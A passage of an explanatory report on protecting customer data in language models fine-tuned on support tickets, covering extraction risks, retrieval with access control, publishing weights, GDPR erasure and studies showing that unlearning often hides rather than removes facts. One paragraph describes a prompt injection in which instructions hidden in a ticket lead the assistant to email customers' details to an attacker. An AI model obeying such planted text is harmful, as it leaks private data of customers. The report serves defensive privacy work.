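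A login makes it harder to reach the model. This helps most when only support agents can log in, because they are already allowed to read the tickets. If anyone can register with an email address, the main benefit is that the company can limit and monitor each account. Many operators don't seem to require a login at all. Paganini (2026), in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2% of which had an HTTP authentication gate. Some of the others may check their users in a different way.

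A query limit makes repeated attempts harder. The table shows the chance of extracting one customer's number in a day if each account is limited to 100 queries.

| Chance per attempt | One account | Ten accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 0.001 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.1 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The limit protects weakly memorized numbers fairly well if attackers can't easily open more accounts. It does almost nothing to protect a strongly memorized number like Varga's, which would probably come out on the first or second attempt. It also slows down anyone who wants every customer's number, since asking once about each of 200,000 customers from one account would take 2,000 days.

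Withholding token probabilities makes it harder to tell a memorized number from an invented one and blocks attacks that score each possible token. An attacker can still estimate the probabilities by asking repeatedly. If 81 of 100 replies end in 0147, the attacker doesn't need the exact figure. If 0147 appears once in 1,000 replies, it may be no more common than several wrong endings, and finding out would take thousands of queries. Withholding probabilities therefore works best with a query limit.

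Monitoring makes a long attack harder to hide. An account that asks for 50 different customers' numbers in an hour stands out, and the company can block it, but a single question about Varga looks like any other. To investigate incidents, the company also needs a record of prompts and replies, which Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* recommends keeping. This record will contain every number the assistant gives out, so it needs the same protection as the tickets. Monitoring can also break a promise to customers, as when MiniMax's system stored links from zero-retention requests in its security logs.

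An output filter checks the model's reply before the user sees it. A company could block every phone number except its own helpline, or only the numbers on a list of customers. That list would be another sensitive file to guard, and a blocked reply would confirm that a number belonged to a customer. Free text is harder to filter because a private complaint has no fixed format. Exact-match filters miss altered copies, while looser ones block more harmless replies.

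A filter also protects only the service it is attached to. If another team at the company uses the same model without the filter to draft marketing emails, Varga's number could appear in an email.

### Fetching tickets when someone needs them

The main alternative is to keep private tickets out of training. The company trains its assistant on manuals and invented tickets, and leaves the real ones in the database. When an employee asks a question, the assistant answers by retrieval-augmented generation, searching only the tickets that employee is allowed to read.

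Suppose Dara supports customers in the north, where Ilse Varga lives, and Emil supports customers in the south. Each may read only their own region's tickets. Both ask the assistant for Varga's callback number.

| Step | Dara | Emil |
|---|---|---|
| The server checks who is logged in | Northern support | Southern support |
| The database applies its access rule | 120,000 northern tickets | 80,000 southern tickets |
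| The program searches those tickets for "Ilse Varga" | Five tickets | No tickets |
| The program builds the prompt | Her question and the five tickets | His question only |
| The model replies | 555-0147 | No ticket found |

Emil can't get the number from the model by rewording his question or claiming to be Dara, because it is in neither the weights nor his prompt. The model might still invent a number, so the program should instruct it to reply that it found no ticket. If Dara moves to the southern team, the database applies her new permissions to her next question without anyone having to retrain the model.

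The program has to apply the access rule before it builds the prompt. A program might instead search all 200,000 tickets and then instruct the model not to reveal those from other regions. Emil's prompt would then contain Varga's number, and nothing would keep him from seeing it if the model failed to follow the instruction.

Retrieval requires a search and a longer prompt for each answer. An assistant fine-tuned on all the tickets might learn the fix for an unusual router fault from a northern ticket and use it to help southern customers. With retrieval, Emil's assistant can't access that ticket, but an engineer could write up the fix without any customer details and add it to the manual.

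### When the permission check fails

Fetched text can still leak if the permissions are wrong, and there are several common ways for this to happen:

- The search program uses an account that may read every ticket, and a programmer forgets to restrict the results to those the employee may read.
- The program keeps its own copy of the permissions and updates it every night. If Dara loses access to northern tickets in the morning, she can still search them until then.
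- The server saves answers to common questions and reuses Dara's answer when Emil asks the same thing.
- Someone has accidentally shared a file with the whole company. Few people would have come across it before, but the assistant now finds it for anyone who asks a relevant question.

Each of these is an ordinary access-control fault. An engineer can find and correct the faulty rule, then test the fix by logging in as Emil and searching for northern tickets. If any appear, the rule is still wrong. Failing to extract a ticket from a fine-tuned model is much weaker evidence that the ticket can't be extracted.

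A correct permission check doesn't stop every leak. An attacker could hide instructions for the assistant in a support ticket. When Dara asks about that ticket, the assistant might use her permissions to follow them, for example by emailing other customers' details to the attacker. To reduce this risk, Microsoft recommends giving each tool only the permissions it needs and requiring confirmation for high-risk actions. An assistant that only looks up tickets shouldn't be able to send email.

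Retrieval also puts Varga's ticket into a prompt. If the company sends its prompts to an outside service, the ticket faces the same risks as Moore's fake keys. If someone later trains a model on the stored prompts, her number may end up in the weights after all. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* reports that Dragos recommends going directly to the companies that run the models instead of through reseller marketplaces. The company could also run the model on its own hardware, though Dragos thinks this makes sense for most teams only for their most sensitive work. The cheapest complete machine on Dragos's list costs $6,950.

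### Separate models or modules for each group

If the assistant has to learn from real tickets, the company can train a separate model for each group of employees with the same permissions. A model trained on northern tickets may reveal Varga's number to Dara, but she is already allowed to read it. The company must then deny Emil access to that model.

A model with 1 billion parameters, stored in 16 bits each, takes 2 gigabytes, so separate full copies for 50 groups would take 100 gigabytes. With LoRA, the groups can share one base model and each have a small added module. A module with 5.6 million parameters takes about 11 megabytes, so the base model and 50 modules together take less than 2.6 gigabytes.

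Overlapping permissions are a bigger problem. With n departments, employees could have access to any of 2ⁿ − 1 combinations of departments' records. That is 7 combinations for three departments and 1,023 for ten. The server could instead add the modules for two departments to the same base model:

W = W₀ + α × B₁A₁ + α × B₂A₂

This needs only one module per department, but the company trained the modules separately, so combining them may give worse answers than a model trained on both sets of records.

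Each module also learns from fewer tickets, so a module for a small department may work less well and may memorize more of each ticket. Memorization isn't a breach while only that department uses the module. But if the server loads the wrong module for Emil, he can try to extract anything in its training data.

Separate modules work well for a few large groups whose permissions seldom change, but retrieval is better when permissions differ from one ticket to the next. A company can also combine them, using modules for a department's writing style and retrieval for facts about its customers.

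### Publishing the weights

Query limits, logins, monitoring and output filters work only if every query goes through the company's server, so they stop working once the company publishes the model's weights.

An attacker with the weights can compute the probabilities of the last four digits of Varga's number without sampling. The first of these digits takes one run of the model, the second takes 10, the third 100 and the fourth 1,000, because each possible beginning needs its own run. After 1,111 runs, the attacker has the exact probability of all 10,000 endings. A user limited to 100 queries a day would need more than 11 days to send that many, and wouldn't see the probabilities.

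The company also can't undo publication, because removing the file from its website doesn't remove it from other people's computers. A licence that prohibits extraction may give the company a legal claim, but it doesn't stop anyone from trying. Publishing only a LoRA module carries the same risk, because the 11-megabyte module may contain Varga's number, and anyone with the base model can combine the two.

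### As strict as the most sensitive record?

One possible rule is to guard a model as strictly as the most sensitive record in its training data. This rule is sensible for the broadband company's fine-tuned assistant, because it would limit use to support staff and require at least as much protection for the weights as for the exported tickets.

For other models the rule is too strict. CommonPool contains passports, so under this rule nobody could release a model trained on it, however unlikely the model was to reproduce one. The rule also applies regardless of safeguards in training. If the company trains with differential privacy at ε = 1 for each customer, an attacker's chance of guessing Varga's last four digits rises from 1 in 10,000 to at most 2.7 in 10,000. Her ticket is as sensitive as before, but the model reveals very little about it.

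The rule can also be too lenient, because it treats 200,000 tickets together as no more sensitive than the most sensitive ticket. Anyone who steals the weights can try to extract all the tickets. That is a good reason to protect the weights more strictly than any single ticket, which is consistent with Microsoft's severity ratings.

Sometimes the rule gives no clear answer. Suppose a model trains on two equally sensitive personnel files, one that only Dara's manager may read and one that only Emil's manager may read. The rule doesn't determine which manager may use the model. Bhatt and colleagues propose a stricter rule, under which users must be allowed to read every training record. Under that rule, neither manager may use the model, so the company should train two models or use retrieval. The simpler rule works where permissions are ranked, as with security clearances, if anyone cleared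 for the most sensitive record may also read all the others.

For a model fine-tuned on private records, the stricter rule is a reasonable default. A company that wants to relax it should have evidence about the weights, such as a low ε for each customer, backed up by tests in which someone with full access to the model tried and failed to extract planted records. Failed attempts through the chat window aren't enough, because the filter alone may have blocked them.

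## Deleting a record after training

Suppose Ilse Varga switches to another provider and asks the broadband company to erase her data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to erasure, with exceptions, and the company agrees to her request. An engineer then has to find everything that contains her five tickets or was made from them.

### From the database to the weights

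| Where her data is | What the engineer does | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket database and its search index | Deletes the tickets and rebuilds the index | Search for her name and number |
| Exported training set and its copies | Deletes her lines from every copy in the export log | Search each file |
| Backups | Lets them expire, and deletes her tickets again after any restore | Restore one on a test machine and search it |
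| Fine-tuned assistant | Has no row to delete | No search can find the number in the weights |
| Models derived from the assistant | Has to find them first | The same problem, once for each model |

The first three rows are ordinary data engineering. Backups are harder because removing one ticket may mean rewriting a whole archive. The company can instead keep a list of deleted ticket numbers and remove those tickets after every restore and before every training run. All of this depends on good records, because the search will miss any copy that nobody logged, such as an export a colleague copied to a laptop.

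Deleting the tickets does not change the weights of a model already trained on them. Shi Zenglin, a computer scientist who works on unlearning, makes the same point about deleted chats in 王's newspaper article *删了聊天记录，大模型就真的忘了吗？* (2026).

Models derived from the assistant are easy to overlook. Another team may have trained a smaller model to imitate the assistant's answers, or trained another model on synthetic tickets the assistant wrote. Either model could have memorized Varga's number, and correcting the assistant doesn't remove it from either.

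### Retraining without the record

The most reliable remedy is to delete her tickets from the training set and fine-tune the base model again, which removes everything the assistant learned from them. The company's ten million tokens are less than a millionth of the text that Apertus trained on, so retraining is realistic for the company but not for the developer of a large base model.

The engineer should search the training set for the number as well as the ticket identifiers, because a neighbour's ticket may contain it too. If the base model learned the number from a public web page, fine-tuning again won't remove it.

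An auditor can't verify any of this from the finished weights, which don't show what data produced them. But if the company keeps the exact training set, code and random settings, the auditor can confirm that the tickets are absent, repeat the run and compare the results.

### Training in separable parts

SISA, which Bourtoule and colleagues proposed in 2021, makes retraining cheaper. Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Amnesia*, describe it as sharded retraining. The letters stand for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated:

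1. The company divides its 200,000 tickets into 20 shards of 10,000 and trains a separate model on each.
2. It feeds each shard to its model in slices, and saves the model before every new slice.
3. To answer a customer, it combines the predictions of all 20 models.
4. To delete Varga's tickets, it goes back to the last version saved before her slice and trains that one model again from there.

If her tickets are in the eighth of ten equal slices, the company repeats only the last three. It should keep all five of her tickets in the same slice, or one request could affect several models. Savings also shrink as requests accumulate. For S shards and m requests from customers in random shards, the expected share of models to retrain is:

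share = 1 − (1 − 1/S)ᵐ

With 20 shards, that is 5% for one request, 40% for ten and 92% for fifty.

SISA removes as much as full retraining does, and an auditor has to repeat only one shard's run. However, the company has to run 20 models for each answer, and each has learned from only a twentieth of the tickets. SISA also doesn't protect the number before deletion. Suppose one model gives each correct digit a probability of 0.95 and the other 19 spread their probability evenly over the ten digits. The average is 0.14 for each correct digit and 0.095 for each wrong one, so greedy decoding still returns 0147.

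*Co-LMLM* (2026) describes a different design, in which a language model learns to look facts up in an external memory instead of storing them itself. Deleting entries from that memory let the model pass a standard forgetting test without becoming less useful.

### Approximate unlearning

Approximate unlearning changes the existing weights so that the model behaves as if it had never trained on the record. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training step:

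θ_new = θ + η × ∇ℓ(θ; x)

This raises the loss on Varga's ticket, but it has no built-in stopping point. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) reports tests in which the method reduced the usefulness scores of three models to zero. The ruined models also failed the forgetting test, which compares an unlearned model with one that never saw the data. Shi's team saw a similar failure with another method, in a model that would have scored well on a test that counted only leaked facts. When they asked the model where someone lived, it repeated a single word, and it gave the same word when they asked about hair colour in a photograph.

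Negative preference optimization (NPO) makes the push weaker as the answer becomes less likely. For a prompt x and an answer y to forget, its loss is:

L = (2/β) × log(1 + (p_new(y | x) / p_old(y | x))^β)

With β = 1, the push on the answer's log-probability starts at 1 and falls to 0.02 once the answer is a hundredth as likely as before. With gradient ascent, the push would stay at 1.

A hundredfold reduction may not be enough for a phone number. If the assistant had an 81% chance of completing Varga's number before the reduction, it would have a 0.81% chance afterward, which is still 81 times the chance of guessing it at random. An attacker would need about 123 attempts on average.

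### The Microsoft and Massachusetts study

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) tested how well unlearning methods withstand an attacker. Microsoft Research publicized the experiment on November 30, 2026, in *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*. The researchers fine-tuned a single small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They then applied four unlearning methods to make it forget the 40 questions about two of those authors.

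A second model wrote prompts in eight styles that reworded the questions or put them in a different setting, and it revised the prompts that failed. A third model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the true answer it revealed. The researchers counted any score above 0.2 as a recovery.

| Method | What it does | Forget quality | Replies counted as recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | Makes the old answers less likely | 0.919 | 72.8% |
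| SimNPO | A simpler version of NPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | Also rewards plausible alternative answers | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | Redirects the model's internal activity on the forgotten text | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| No unlearning | | | 87.5% |

Forget quality is the p-value of a test that compares the unlearned model with one trained without the two authors' data. A high value means the test found no clear difference, which is more likely with only 40 questions. RMU, the method behind the widely reported 84.3%, also did worst on this test.

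The recovery rates probably overstate how much the models retained. Gupta and colleagues don't give a rate for a model that had never trained on the two authors, and some answers are easy to guess, including their main example, that an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City. One of the researchers checked ten replies by hand and found that the automatic scorer had been wrong about three, including two false answers it had counted as recoveries.

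Other replies can't plausibly be guesses. One model output the name of the French literary prize that the same author had supposedly won. Another reproduced a whole sentence about how a father's artistic skills and a mother's knowledge of sociology had shaped the second author's style. The models had therefore retained some of the facts, and the standard test had failed to detect them.

### Hidden or removed

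Evidence from inside the models also suggests that unlearning often hides knowledge. 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026) reports on a study in which Anthropic examined 23 models that had unlearned hacking knowledge. Some scored close to chance on multiple-choice questions. But when the researchers removed the answer letters and compared the probabilities of the answers, 14 of the 23 still ranked the correct one first on most questions they could answer before unlearning. In several models, resetting a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons made some of the suppressed answers rank first again.

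The same article describes an earlier test by Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger. They took models that had undergone unlearning, retrained them on some of the forgotten facts, and then asked about others that nobody could infer from the first group. Accuracy on the second group returned to 88% of its level before unlearning.

One dataset in that research was an important exception. It paired names with random birthdays, and a reviewer noticed that some names had two. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM* reports that once the researchers fixed this, their attack could no longer recover the birthdays. Varga's phone number is much more like a random birthday than like a fact about hacking, so this result is encouraging for the company, though it shows only that one attack failed. The researchers also concluded that invented facts taught by fine-tuning may be an unreliable way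 to study unlearning, which is a reason for caution about TOFU too.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, finds no standard evaluation that reliably separates suppression from real forgetting. Indirect questions that combine several facts often recover more information than direct ones, according to *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026). *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that attacks which optimize a model's numerical input can make it produce any information, so extracting Varga's number this way wouldn't prove that the model had kept it.

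The best way to test unlearning is to compare the model with one trained without Varga's tickets, but a company that has such a model can simply use it instead. A test that takes less computation is to plant invented customers in the tickets before training, unlearn half of them, and rank all 10,000 possible endings for each customer's number. If the unlearning worked, the true endings for the unlearned customers should rank no higher than those for invented customers who were never in the training set. This tests the unlearning method, but it doesn't show whether Varga's own number can still be extracted.

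### Unlearning in one language

A customer might write to the assistant in German after the company has made it unlearn her ticket in English. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) tested whether forgetting carries over between languages. They taught Qwen2.5-7B the TOFU facts in one language, made it unlearn some of them in the same language or another, and then asked about them again in the first language. The scores reflect how often another model judged an answer to mean the same as the true one.

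| Language of the facts | Score before unlearning | Points lost after unlearning in that language | Points lost after unlearning in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 99 | 95 | 55 |
| German | 90 | 86 | 41 |
| Russian | 95 | 90 | 10 |
| Chinese | 82 | 77 | 0 |

Languages that share an alphabet or a family with English tended to lose more performance. The researchers then calculated how unlearning other authors had shifted the model's internal activity, and reversed that shift. This recovered about half of the lost performance in Qwen and 90% in Gemma2-9B, even though the correction contained none of the forgotten facts. These are best-case figures for an attacker, because the researchers tuned the strength of the correction on the facts they wanted to recover.

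Farashah and colleagues trained a model on the same facts in ten languages and found that unlearning them in one language mostly left them intact in the others. In Lizzo and Heck's study, unlearning in English also worked for questions in Spanish, Italian and romanized Hindi, but not for questions in Hindi script. *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) reports that unlearning in English almost eliminated access to the facts in Bengali, while unlearning in Bengali left about half of the access in English.

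Gupta and colleagues' more reassuring result, that only 2.95% of plain translated questions recovered a forgotten fact, isn't good evidence that forgetting carried over to other languages. Their model had learned the facts in English, so it may have been unable to answer many of those questions even before unlearning. Xiang and colleagues' English-taught model, for example, scored only 10 to 15 in other languages before any unlearning. The company should have the model unlearn a ticket in the language the agent wrote it in, then test the model in every language the assistant accepts.

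### Suppressing the answer

The company can also leave the weights unchanged and block Varga's number with an output filter, which removes nothing from the model. Anyone can check the filter by asking for the number, but that doesn't show what the weights contain.

Suppression also conflicts with the deletion request, because a filter that blocks a specific number has to keep some form of it. Storing a hash of the number helps little, since anyone who obtains the hash can hash all ten million seven-digit numbers and look for a match. Blocking every phone number except the helpline avoids this problem.

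Adding text or learned inputs to the prompt is another form of suppression. Gupta and colleagues tested two such methods, and both did worse when the number of authors to forget rose from two to twenty. Forget quality fell from 0.405 to 0.006 for one method and from 0.266 to 0.001 for the other.

### Do weights contain personal data?

Whether the GDPR requires the company to change the model depends partly on whether the model's weights contain personal data, and European regulators have disagreed about that.

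The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information concluded in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (July 2024) that language models store no personal data. On this view, Varga could demand that her tickets and outputs about her be erased, but not that the weights be changed. The commissioner reasons that a model splits a name such as "Mia Müller" into fragments and keeps only mathematical relationships between fragments, none of which refers to a person. The commissioner accepts that fine-tuned models sometimes reproduce training data, but argues that a match may be a coincidence and that an extraction attack may be illegal or take disproportionate effort.

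The argument about fragments is too broad because it would also apply to databases. A database stores a name as a series of numeric codes, and those codes count as personal data because someone can turn them back into the name. The argument about effort is more persuasive for a rare passage in a huge web-trained model, but it fails for an assistant that completes Varga's number after one short prompt.

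The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, took a different position that December. Under EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024* (2024), regulators have to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. Two likelihoods must both be "insignificant":

- that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model;
- that someone could obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not.

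Regulators must consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The EDPB sets no numerical threshold, but an 81% chance per attempt clearly fails. A filter on the website might help meet the second condition, but not the first if someone could obtain the weights. Retraining without Varga's tickets addresses only her data, and the model must still pass for everyone else whose tickets remain. Training with a low ε for each customer would be much stronger evidence.

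The two positions also differ on models whose developers broke the law during training. The Hamburg commissioner holds that such a breach doesn't make it unlawful to use the model. The EDPB agrees if the developer has made the model anonymous before anyone puts it to use. The GDPR still applies to any personal data that a company then collects from users, but the earlier breach shouldn't make that processing unlawful. If the model still contains personal data, the breach may affect whether using it is lawful, and a company that deploys someone else's model should first make an appropriate check of how the developer trained it. The law firm Simmons & Simmons warns in *Do LLMs actually store data?* that this check would take considerable effort.

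After the opinion, Germany's federal regulator, the BfDI, held its *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models* until August 31, 2025. The Munich judgment on song lyrics, GEMA v OpenAI, followed that November. It was about copyright, so it doesn't decide what counts as personal data. But its finding that weights can contain copies is hard to reconcile with the Hamburg commissioner's premise that training leaves only abstract patterns.
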